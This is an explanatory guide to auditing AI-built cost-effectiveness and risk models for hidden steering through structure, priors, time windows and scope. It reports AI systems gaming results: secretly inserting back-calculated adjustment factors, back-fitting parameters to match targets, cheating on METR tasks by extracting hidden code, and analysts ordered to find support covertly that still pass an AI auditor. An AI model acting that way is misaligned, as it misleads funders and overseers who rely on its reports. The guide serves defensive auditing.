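# How to audit AI-built strategy models for hidden steering

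## What a strategy model is and how it can lean when every number is right

A strategy model is a quantitative model built to help people choose between courses of action. The most common kind is the cost-effectiveness estimate, which compares a programme's cost with the good it does. A Fermi estimate reaches a rough answer by multiplying a few guesses, and a risk model estimates how likely something is to go wrong and how bad it would be. Health agencies use such models to decide which drugs to pay for, and foundations use them to choose between grants. A full health-economic model used to take a team of specialists months. AI systems now build a working one in under an hour, often for a reader who saw none of the work.

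A strategy model can lean towards one answer even when every number in it is right, because much of what decides the answer is not a number. The obvious check, comparing each number with its source, can therefore miss the lean.

### The parts of a model

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) presents several estimates that the foundation's staff made for real grants. In one, they estimate whether funding a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis would meet the foundation's bar of roughly $2,000 worth of benefit per dollar spent.

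To answer it, the staff needed parameters, meaning numbers that someone can in principle check against a source. They expected 5.5 million people to be on treatment by the time the drug was ready. About 6% of such patients die, and the staff guessed that a successful drug would cut that by a tenth. They put uptake at 60%, the healthy life lost with each death at 27 years, and the cost of all the trials and the rollout at $7 million. From these parameters, the equation gives about 19,900 deaths averted a year, worth $54 billion at the foundation's valuation of $100,000 per healthy year. Multiplying that value by a 40% chance that the trials succeed and dividing by the cost gives a return of about 3,000 to one, which leads to a recommendation to fund.

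A model's structure is everything in it except the parameter values: the equations, the steps, what the modeller counts and leaves out, the time span and the output measure. In the tuberculosis estimate, the structural choices include counting deaths but not quality of life, and leaving out a new diagnostic test that the same grant would support. Another is the assumption that the grant speeds up a drug that would eventually have existed anyway. The foundation applies this assumption to all its research grants, and no source could confirm it for this drug. The length of the speed-up, however, is a parameter. Staff first set it at one year and later thought three years was more accurate, a change that alone triples the result.

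A prior is the probability distribution that a modeller assigns to a quantity before applying the evidence. Suppose a small trial finds that a drug cuts deaths by 50%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. An analyst who starts from the view that most drugs do little (a bell curve centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 10 points) ends with an estimate of 10%. An analyst who starts with no view keeps the 50%, though both have quoted the trial correctly. Priors are numbers, but they are hard to fact-check because, unlike prices, they seldom have a source.

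### Two ways to spend $10 million

In this invented example, a funder asks an AI system to compare two uses of $10 million. Option A is an early-warning network that prevents some deaths every year, and Option B is a stockpile that prevents a larger number once.

| | A: early-warning network | B: stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 400 a year (range 300 to 500) | 2,500, once (range 1,875 to 3,125) |
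| Duration | 10 years (range 8 to 12) | does not apply |
| Total deaths averted | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Cost per death averted | $2,500 | $4,000 |

The totals and costs in the table are the base case, the model's result with every parameter at its central value. The model recommends A in the base case, and every parameter has a source.

The equation for A multiplies deaths averted per year by the number of years. This assumes, without a source, that the network averts 400 deaths in its tenth year, just as it did in its first. Real networks may become less effective as equipment ages and trained staff leave. Whether this one does is a question of fact, but the model contains no number for it. Had the AI written "yearly loss of effect: 0%", a fact-checker would have asked where the zero came from. Without that line, there is nothing to look up, even though a steady enough decline would put B ahead.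 The range on the duration doesn't account for such a decline either, because it covers only how long the network runs.

### Steering and where it comes from

Steering is a systematic push towards one conclusion, so it does not average out over many runs. If we run the model above ten thousand times, drawing each input at random from its range, the results will scatter. But every run uses the constant-effect equation, so if the network effect actually fades, every run will make A look better than it is.

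The definition leaves motive out on purpose, because the same push can come from four quite different places.

The most ordinary explanation is error. The AI may have written a constant effect simply because it is the easiest kind to write. *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools*, Hirst and Yakob's abstract for a November 2026 conference, describes an ordinary error of this sort. They asked two AI systems to rebuild a published model of pain treatment, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, misread the inputs for how long therapy lasts. Its cost for tramadol came out about 10% too low and its cost for buprenorphine about 18% too low, which tilted the cost comparison towards buprenorphine without anyone intending it.

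Steering can also come from an AI's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. If the funder's request mentioned that the board was keen on the network, that might be enough. The health economist who writes the blog Healthy Uncertainty spent months getting Anthropic's Claude to rebuild published models, using the published results as targets. He had to teach it to stop "secretly inserting back-calculated adjustment factors to match the targets". Such factors are a clear case of steering, because they are worked out from the desired answer and then added to the model to produce it.

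A leaning learned in training would show up no matter who asked or what answer they hoped for. For example, an AI system might have been trained on thousands of project proposals that treat benefits as permanent, and learned to do the same. The evidence for such leanings is thin. ISPOR's *AI-Assisted Health Economic Modeling*, the outline of a panel session at the professional society for health economics, lists bias from training data as an open problem but doesn't measure it.

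The remaining possibility is a deliberate aim, either the system's own or that of whoever configured it. There is no documented case among strategy models so far, but the possibility belongs on the list because a lot of money can depend on one of these models.

All four causes produce the same readable line in the model, "400 × 10", and an auditor who swaps in a fading effect gets the same new ranking whichever cause was at work. Asking the AI why it chose a constant effect helps little, because it will give a reasonable-sounding explanation in every case. The cause matters later, because a slip calls for a correction, while a leaning casts doubt on everything else the same system has built. A deliberate aim also makes it more likely that the steering is somewhere auditors seldom look, which is a good reason to finish the audit after finding the first fault.

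### AI systems as model builders

Health economics has the best evidence on what AI systems can build, because their models can be checked against the results of published ones. The field usually measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY equals one year in full health.

*Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling* (Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4 programmed two published cancer models fifteen times each. Fourteen of the lung cancer versions and nine of the kidney cancer versions contained no errors, and these error-free versions came within 1% of the published cost-effectiveness ratios. However, the researchers did a lot of the work, writing 33 separate prompts for the lung model and simplifying one calculation in the kidney model that GPT-4 could not manage in a single prompt.

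By 2026 most of that help was no longer needed. In *Evaluation of Off-the-Shelf Agent-Based AI Tool Claude Code for Rapid Replication*, Imre, Németh and Nagy gave Anthropic's programming agent a paper on a Swedish dementia-prevention programme and its supplement, with no specialist prompting. The agent rebuilt the model within an hour for less than $2. They report a match within 3%, though their figure for years lived with dementia is off by 3.6%. Healthy Uncertainty puts the time from a written description to a working model at about 15 minutes.

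Errors tend to grow as a result gets closer to the decision, so the accuracy figures need some care. Both systems that Hirst and Yakob tested matched the published total QALYs almost exactly. But a funding decision is based on the difference between two treatments, and for the cancer model in the same test, that difference ranged from 82.5% to 105.8% of the published value, depending on the system and the model structure. Amdahl and Grindley, in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, found the same pattern across seven models. The average error was 0.1% on life-years and QALYs, but 2.0% on net monetary benefit (the value of the health gained minus its cost), with a worst case of 19%. They were testing their own employer's product, which is fairly typical of this literature. *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI* covers 25 studies, over 90% of them conference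 abstracts from commercial authors, and most of the 2026 results are also abstracts.

A close match to published results can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, asked ChatGPT 5 to rebuild a model of an antidepressant. The code ran the first time, but its results didn't match the published ones. ChatGPT then identified three parameters that the original paper had not fully reported and offered to "back-fit" plausible values for them. With those values, the results matched. Hawkins and colleagues disclose this and count it as a success, which it may be for their purpose. But it is a warning for auditors, because adjusting three values to hit a known target will produce a match whether or not the values are true.

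Rebuilding a model is only part of model-building, which Reason and colleagues divide into four phases: conceptualising the model, estimating its parameters, constructing it and validating it. Their test covered construction. Sarkar, Patel and Cook, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence as a Co-Developer of Health Economic Models*, tried nearly the whole sequence with three copies of Claude. The first gathered evidence on two drugs for adult ADHD, the second built a model in Excel, and the third checked it and resolved twelve faults. People then found invalid references and wrongly extracted inputs that the check had missed, and Sarkar and colleagues concluded that humans were still needed for structural judgement.

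Structural judgement is hard to see from outside. In a replication, most of the structure comes from the published paper, but even then the paper leaves gaps. *What Must Be Explicit?*, by Neeraj and Sadler, lists fourteen conventions, such as how to discount future costs, that they had to spell out before an AI system would implement a cancer model correctly. Experienced modellers fill these in without thinking, yet several of the fourteen changed the model's output. Healthy Uncertainty argues more generally that two modellers, or two AI systems, can follow the same written instructions without error and still get different results. Its author's automated checks do not protect against this, because, according to *The r-hta-markov-replicator Skill; reflections from pilot test*, they "will not detect flawed assumptions or inappropriate methods".

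The person who commissioned the model may not know what it assumes either. In *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility*, White, Shah and Milev had one analyst rebuild the same model twice with AI help, once by handing over the whole job and once piece by piece. The two versions agreed within 1%. When quizzed without the code in view, the analyst made 14 claims about the handed-over version's behaviour without having verified them, compared with one for the other version. With only one analyst, graded by language models, the numbers are illustrative at best. But they fit the complaint in the ISPOR panel's outline that the process behind AI-built models is "opaque" and that humans justify the assumptions afterwards.

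A single modelling choice can determine whether a drug appears to add QALYs or take them away. Weiss (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*, used Claude Code to program a model he had designed himself. The trial's follow-up was still short, so he had to extend the survival curves decades beyond the data. Two standard families of curve, the Weibull and the generalised gamma, fit the trial's survival data about equally well. With the Weibull, the new drug costs $1.64 million per QALY gained. With the generalised gamma, patients on the drug end up with fewer QALYs than patients without it. The trial, the prices and the quality-of-life scores are the same in both. Weiss fixed his main method before calculating any cost-effectiveness result and reported all the alternatives. The drug is far too expensive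 under every one of them, so the choice of curve doesn't change the verdict. If the decision were closer, a less careful write-up could steer it by showing one curve and leaving out the others.

Outside health, AI systems write rougher models even faster. Squiggle AI, a tool from the research group QURI, takes a question in plain English and returns a Fermi or cost-effectiveness model of 100 to 200 lines, usually within three minutes and for 10 to 35 cents. In one example, it compared giving a billion dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation with spending the same sum on restoring Notre-Dame. Its core calculation, 12 lines long, estimated 8 million QALYs for the first and 9,000 for the second. QURI warns users not to trust the default distributions or the key assumptions. It also says that the outputs often leave out important considerations and that different runs often reach very different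 results. The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer language models were still overconfident, at least for a while. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports that when language models gave ranges they were supposed to be 99% sure of, the true value fell inside about 65% of the time. AI is also taking on some of the checking, and the charity evaluator GiveWell already uses an AI model to catch errors in its own estimates.

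### The order of work

An audit starts with what is cheap and easy to settle and moves towards what is slow and open to argument.

1. Fix the question and get the record. Write down the options and the output measure before looking at the answer, then collect the code, the instructions the AI received and any versions it discarded.
2. Trace the numbers. Follow each parameter back to the observation or judgement it came from. There is little point in testing a model whose central values are wrong.
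3. Vary the inputs. Find out which of them can change the recommendation, and how far they would have to move.
4. Test the structure. Feed the model extreme values, past data and swapped options, and see whether it behaves as it should.
5. Compare rivals. Build a second model of the same decision on different but defensible lines, and see whether the recommendation survives.

The tracing would reveal no fault in the model that favours the early-warning network, because varying the model's inputs cannot reveal a fade that is not one of them. Auditors only question the equation itself at step 4.

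## How structure and priors decide the answer

The constant effect assumed in "400 × 10" is only one of the choices that can bias the model of the early-warning network (Option A). Each row of the table below changes one thing in that model. A modeller could defend each change, and none contradicts a sourced number. The stockpile (Option B) stays at 2,500 deaths averted, or $4,000 per death averted.

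| Change to the model of A | Deaths averted by A | Cost per death averted | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 4,000 | $2,500 | A |
| Persistence: the effect fades by 20% a year | 1,785 | $5,600 | B |
| Prior: the modeller doubts that networks vary much | 1,600 | $6,250 | B |
| Steps: five conditions must hold, each 90% likely | 2,362 | $4,230 | B |
| Single figure: a 15% fade stands in for an uncertain one | 2,142 | $4,670 | B |
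| Window: only the first five years count | 2,000 | $5,000 | B |
| Scope: running costs of $700,000 a year count too | 4,000 | $4,250 | B |

A modeller who wanted to recommend the stockpile would need only one of these, and could pick whichever was easiest to defend.

### Persistence

If the network loses 20% of its effect each year, it averts 400 deaths in the first year, 320 in the second, 256 in the third and so on. Over ten years that adds up to 400 × (1 − 0.8^10)/0.2, or about 1,785 deaths. A loss of only about 11% a year is enough to make the two options equal. At a 20% annual loss, the network would avert only 2,000 deaths even if it ran forever.

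The best real example comes from a human-built model. GiveWell recommends programmes that give schoolchildren cheap drugs against parasitic worms. It values them mainly for the extra income the children earn as adults, and the evidence for that income comes almost entirely from one trial in Kenya. Researchers followed up with participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and GiveWell averaged the results into a single gain of about 11.5%. It discounted this gain heavily because the evidence was weak, then assumed that the gain starts eight years after treatment and holds steady for 40 years.

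In 2022, the Happier Lives Institute, a group of charity researchers, tried to replicate GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of deworming. *Deworming and decay* reports that the gain shrinks by about 12% a year across the trial's follow-ups. Including that decline in the model cut the total benefit by 60%, which would have put nearly all the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended below its funding bar of ten times the cost-effectiveness of handing out cash. The institute used the same trial as GiveWell, so checking GiveWell's figures against the trial would not have settled the disagreement. The institute's researchers could not find any mention on GiveWell's website of the choice to leave out the decline. When they asked, GiveWell's staff said they knew about the decline in the data and had never publicly explained why they left it out.

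GiveWell had reasons to doubt the decline. The three estimates are noisy, and their confidence intervals overlap. Many participants were still in school at the first follow-up, and the researchers began counting farm profits only at the second. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen therefore gave 50% weight to a real decline and 50% to a constant effect measured with noise. This lowered the estimated total benefit by 10%.

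Part of the gap between 60% and 10% comes from the starting value chosen for the fading effect. If the effect fades, it must have been larger than average in the early years. GiveWell wanted a higher starting value than the institute had used. In a February 2023 update to its post, the institute called this reasonable and put the reduction at 10% to 30%. An auditor who adds a fade to someone else's model can also set the starting value too low or too high.

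### Priors

Suppose the estimate that the network averts 400 deaths a year comes from one study with a standard error of 200, which is more uncertainty than the range of 300 to 500 allows for. Two analysts read the study, and both expect a typical network to avert about 100 deaths a year, so they use normal (bell-shaped) priors with that mean. They disagree only about how much networks differ from one another, which they express as the prior's standard deviation.

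For normal distributions, the updated estimate lies between the prior mean and the study's result. The share of the distance it moves is the prior's variance (its standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of the prior's and the study's variances. The first analyst uses a prior standard deviation of 100, so the share is 10,000/(10,000 + 40,000), or 0.2, and her estimate moves from 100 to 160 deaths a year. The second uses 400, which gives a share of 0.8 and an estimate of 340. Over ten years they expect 1,600 and 3,400 deaths averted, so the first total is below the stockpile's 2,500 and the second is above it. The two options tie when the prior's standard deviation is 200, and few funders would think to ask what standard deviation was used.

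GiveWell's deworming estimate depends far more on its prior. Before looking at the trial, its researchers thought a gain of about 1% in income was plausible. The trial found about 10%, and they settled on 1.4%, which is roughly a twentieth of the way from their prior to the trial's result. Their scepticism is reasonable, because a lasting 10% rise in income is a lot to expect from a few cheap pills and no second trial has confirmed it.

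But the same prior also flattened the decline. Cohen updated from 1% separately at each follow-up, which turned measured gains of 0.23, 0.19 and 0.07 log units (for small effects, 0.01 is roughly 1%) into 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. The gain fell by about 70% in the data but by less than 20% in the model.

GiveWell had also told the Happier Lives Institute that its discount, which removes 87% of the measured effect, already covered problems like decay. If GiveWell's researchers modelled decay explicitly, they would reduce the discount to keep the total plausible. The institute objected that someone who finds a fault in one part of a calculation should correct only that part. This objection is serious for anyone auditing a model, because adjusting a discount to protect the total cancels out every correction the auditor makes.

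Some priors make it impossible for evidence to change the answer. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief, multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility predicts the data, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the AI's prior for the network's yearly effect only covers values between 300 and 500 deaths averted. Even if ten years of monitoring showed 150 deaths averted a year, the estimate would be just above 300. At 300 a year, the network would avert 3,000 deaths over ten years, which still beats the stockpile, so no evidence about the yearly effect could change the recommendation. The constant effect in the original equation works the same way, because it amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on a fade of exactly zero.

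### The number of steps

Suppose the AI had multiplied the network's benefit by the chance that a warning works, and had split that chance into five steps: the sensors detect the outbreak, a laboratory confirms it, officials believe the result, they issue the warning in time, and people act on it. Even at a seemingly generous 90% per step, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%. That reduces the deaths averted from 4,000 to 2,362 and puts the stockpile ahead. With four steps, the network would still have won, with 2,624. The five steps may also count the same failures twice, because a study of a working network would already include warnings that came late or that people ignored.

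*Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a forecast of this kind. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

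The article draws on an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who finds three faults in this style of estimate. Each stage's probability should assume that all earlier stages have happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much those successes would have changed their minds. Forecasters also tend to forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Finally, because people avoid extreme probabilities, a sceptic can push the estimated probability of almost anything towards zero by adding stages. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

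One of his examples was an estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work. The blogger jefftk, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided what probability would make him sign up. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying together the shares of customers who get through each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. He accepted that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that forecasts built this way therefore deserve less trust.

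jefftk is right about the mathematics. The probability that several things all happen equals the product of their conditional probabilities, however many there are. One surprising nomination also can't show that 2% was wrong at the time, and the article itself allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. What remains of the charge concerns the inputs. An auditor can ask whether each probability assumes the earlier steps, whether every step is really necessary, and whether merging two steps changes the total. It should not, if the probabilities are consistent.

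The same method can inflate an estimate when a modeller lists ways for something to happen instead of conditions for it. Ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 5% chance, give a 40% chance that at least one occurs.

How a modeller divides up the possibilities can also shift the probabilities people assign to them. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's judgements lean towards giving every event on a list the same probability. They suggest that people typically start from equal probabilities and adjust too little. If the list for the network is "works" and "fails", failure starts at 50%. If the list for the same network is "works", "loses power", "loses staff" and "raises false alarms", failure starts at 75%.

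*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of an earlier experiment, supports partition priming but reports that it depends on context more than expected. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people showed the same bias even when they gave a lower and an upper probability. These experiments tested people, so they are only a reason to check whether an AI system has the same bias. An auditor can easily check this by asking the system for the same probability with a short list of possible outcomes and then with a long one.

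### Single figures and distributions

A modeller who replaces a range of possible values with its average can reverse the result too. Suppose the network's effect is equally likely to hold steady or to decline by 30% a year. If the modeller uses the average decline of 15% a year, the network averts 2,142 deaths, fewer than the stockpile. If the modeller works out the two cases separately, the network averts 4,000 deaths in one and 1,296 in the other, for an average of 2,648, more than the stockpile. The results differ because, compared with a 15% decline, a steady effect adds far more averted deaths than a 30% decline removes.

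The best-known example of this problem concerns life on other planets. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Estimates of the expected number of civilisations usually multiply several uncertain factors, such as the share of planets where life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use a toy calculation to show what goes wrong when each factor is a single number.

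In a toy model by Sandberg and colleagues, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. If a modeller enters the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range and repeated this many times, the galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time.

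The average number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, so a model that reported only the average would show no difference. In the second version, a small number of very crowded galaxies raise the average, while half of all draws give an expected number below about nine. The average is the wrong output for a decision that depends on the chance of getting nothing, such as the chance that a vaccine programme fails completely.

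A modeller who uses distributions still influences the answer by choosing how wide they are. When Sandberg and colleagues applied their own ranges to the real factors, they found a 52% chance that the expected number of civilisations in our galaxy is below one. Most of that comes from the rate at which life begins, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance was still 41%. When they instead recombined other researchers' published guesses for each factor, the chance was 30%. Their general conclusion holds under both methods, but the exact percentage depends on a width they had to judge for themselves.

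### Scoring rules and time windows

Every model needs a definition of success and a period over which to count successes. If the funder counts only the first five years, the network averts 2,000 deaths and loses the comparison, even with no fade. Five and ten years are both ordinary planning periods.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the choice of both structure and priors. Many start from the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI-testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. In June, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

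If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the time horizon is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is more than 270 hours. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. An AI system writing a risk model might use only one of them and cite it correctly.

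Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can do honest work would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it can achieve by any means might not. The scoring method also matters when there is no cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

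The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend begins. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon doubles about every 196 days with data from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in the same data. Five more doublings, to about 170 hours or a month of full-time work, would take about 15 months on the fastest trend and about 32 on the slowest.

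The longer window uses more data, but its early points come from systems as old as GPT-2. The shorter one may capture a real acceleration, or it may put too much weight on a few recent models. The choice of test tasks also matters. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, and nothing suggests it was aiming for a faster trend.

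### Scope

A modeller also decides what to count. The $10 million builds the network, but if the health ministry must then spend $700,000 a year to run it, the full cost over ten years is $17 million. Each death averted then costs $4,250, slightly more than with the stockpile.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the grant. If the ministry already planned to build the same network in five years, the money buys only five years of warnings, and the estimate for the network returns to 2,000 deaths averted. Side effects are even easier to leave out. After false alarms, people might ignore later warnings, and the stockpile might be useful against a second disease. The model also can't recommend an option it doesn't contain, such as a smaller network with a smaller stockpile.

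The debate among human analysts over deworming offers two examples. *Economic losers*, an evidence review by Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues for the research group SoGive, put deworming at 6 to 10 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, against GiveWell's 12 to 19 times. The lower estimate left deworming slightly below the funding bar. The discussion of the review included a dispute about people outside the programme, in which a commenter argued that if treated people become more productive, their untreated neighbours should lose nothing and might even gain. Whichever side is right, a model that counts only the treated children assumes that the effect on everyone else is zero.

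The other example changes the output measure. GiveWell counts income, while *A can of worms* reports an analysis of deworming's effect on happiness. The effect was not statistically significant, and the analysis concludes that the data give no good grounds for recommending deworming. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, but a donor who cares about happiness could accept all of GiveWell's income figures and still have little reason to fund the programme.

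### Persuading with a model

All these choices can mislead even when they are visible. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives an economic theory of how this works. A sender and a receiver see the same past data. The sender can't alter or hide any of it and supplies only an interpretation, which is a model of how likely the data would be under each possible state of the world. The receiver already has a default model, but she adopts the sender's instead if it makes the data at least as likely, given her prior.

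In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's chance of success has in fact been the same all along, and the investor starts with every value of it equally likely. Counting all five startups, she would estimate a 57% chance that the sixth succeeds. The sender, who wants her to invest, says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter. Counting only those three raises the estimate to 80%.

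The false model also fits the record better. The sequence of two failures and three successes has an 8.3% probability under the sender's model and 1.7% under the true one. The sender has this advantage because he chose the turning point after seeing the results. An AI system that picks a time window or a survival curve after seeing the data has the same advantage.

The receiver's prior limits the sender. Schwartzstein and Sunderam measure how far a model moves her beliefs as the largest factor by which it raises any state's probability. They prove that the best possible fit of any model that produces a given belief is 1 divided by this factor. A model that fits very well makes the data unsurprising, so they shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

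An investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a fund is good and will buy only if that rises to 50%. His belief would have to grow by a factor of 2.5, so no model that gets him there can give the fund's high returns last year a probability above 40%. His default model gives them 35%, which leaves a broker just enough room to persuade him with a model that fits better. If he had started at 10%, the limit would have been 20%, and no model would have worked. If he had started at zero, his belief would have had to grow infinitely, so neither evidence nor persuasion could have moved him.

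Other apparent safeguards protect much less. In the startup example, the investor already had the true model and gave it up, so an honest rival who only states the truth is a weak defence. If she is willing to consider any model, the sender can move her belief to 99%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the rival would do better with a false model that fits more closely than the true one and happens to lead to the right belief. The sender could then move her no higher than 76%.

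Competition between two biased senders doesn't lead the receiver to the truth either. Each sender needs a model that fits the past data better than the other's, and the model that fits best is one that says the past was bound to happen. The receiver learns nothing from such a model, so she is left with her prior.

More data helps only if it has a single reasonable reading. A longer record that is open to interpretation gives the sender more points at which to claim that things changed. Steering is harder when the sender has to give the same model to people with different priors, because a version that convinces one of them may fail with another, so it is worth showing an AI-built model to several people who disagree.

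The theory assumes that receivers ignore the sender's motives and can't come up with models of their own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold when receivers are more suspicious of biased senders. Their theory also leaves out the effort of finding a persuasive model, which *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats as an important practical limit. AI weakens that limit, since a system that can build a model in under an hour can try dozens and present the one that fits best.

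The most important assumption for an audit is that the sender can't influence the receiver's prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a sender who could also supply the prior could lead a sufficiently open receiver to any belief. AI-built strategy models often come with their priors already filled in. To keep the protection of an independent prior, a funder has to write down her own expectations before she opens the model.

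## Evidence that AI analysts can be steered and still pass review

Several research groups have tested how much an AI system's conclusions change when it has a reason to prefer one answer, and two of them also tested whether reviewers object. The researchers openly gave the AI a belief, a wish or an order and had it analyse a dataset. None of the groups asked an AI to build a strategy model or studied a hidden aim, so their results apply to audits of strategy models only by analogy.

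### Orders to find support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) starts from a study in which 29 teams of human analysts used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the football data and two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the analysts had to test whether the assistance slowed the programmers down. The other came from a long-running survey of American voters, and they had to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate. The AI chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical method to use, then had to declare the hypothesis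 supported or not supported.

Four language models did this under five personas, which are instructions that give the AI a role. The standard persona was neutral. The negative persona told the AI that it suspected the hypothesis was false, and the positive one told it that it was convinced the hypothesis was true but had to keep to sound practice. The confirmation-seeking persona told the AI to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis. A stronger version also told it not to mention this in the report, and ended with "I DONT CARE HOW".

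An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own instructions, read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs, including the code and its outputs, and passed 3,303 of them (67%). The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues don't specify whether these two figures cover all runs or only those that passed, but they report that removing the failed runs narrowed the gap without closing it. The positive persona, which merely framed the hypothesis favourably, produced results only modestly different from the negative persona's.

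The auditor's rejection rates varied a great deal by persona and by model:

| Persona | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Standard | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Positive | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The auditor rejected confirmation-seeking runs more than twice as often as neutral ones. But it still passed 43% of the runs in which the analyst was ordered to find support by any means, and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rejection alone is weak evidence of steering, since the auditor also rejected 23% of the neutral runs. This auditor could read every attempt the analyst had made, which someone reviewing a finished report cannot do.

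### A stated belief

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts personas that stated a belief but contained no orders to reach a particular conclusion. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. They wrote two opposing personas for each question. One immigration persona wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other held the opposite views. All the personas ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously.

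Twenty AI agents worked under each persona, for a total of 160. Each agent ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds. A specification is one complete version of the analysis, with its own variables, sample and method. After the tenth round, the agent picked one of its 100 specifications as its headline finding.

On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the AI agents with 42 human teams who had known views on the subject and had analysed the same survey. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams were 2.8 percentage points apart. The AI agents' averages were 2.0 points apart, which Miao and colleagues put at 72% of the human gap. The AI agents' gap also looked far more certain, at 5.7 standard errors compared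 with 0.6 for the human teams.

The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which should remove any real link with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing personas still ended up 0.8 points apart, so the choice of analysis alone can produce at least that much disagreement.

### Exploration and selection

The agents logged everything, so Miao and colleagues could see when the results of opposing agents diverged. In the first round, the results were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap then grew from round to round, as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. It grew again at the end, when each agent chose its headline finding. Miao and colleagues call these processes exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

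On the immigration question, results depended heavily on how an agent measured immigration. Using the flow of new migrants made the odds of a positive result about five times as high, while using the stock of foreign-born residents cut them to about a ninth. Pro-immigration agents had roughly twice the odds of using flows. Both measures are standard, so neither would look odd in a report.

The logs also contain the agents' reasoning. Two agents with opposite personas ran almost the same simple regression, and both got mostly small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent noted a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent noted that differences between countries had probably distorted the result, and planned to adjust for them next. An analyst with no stake might well raise the same reasonable objection, but raising it only against unwelcome results is steering.

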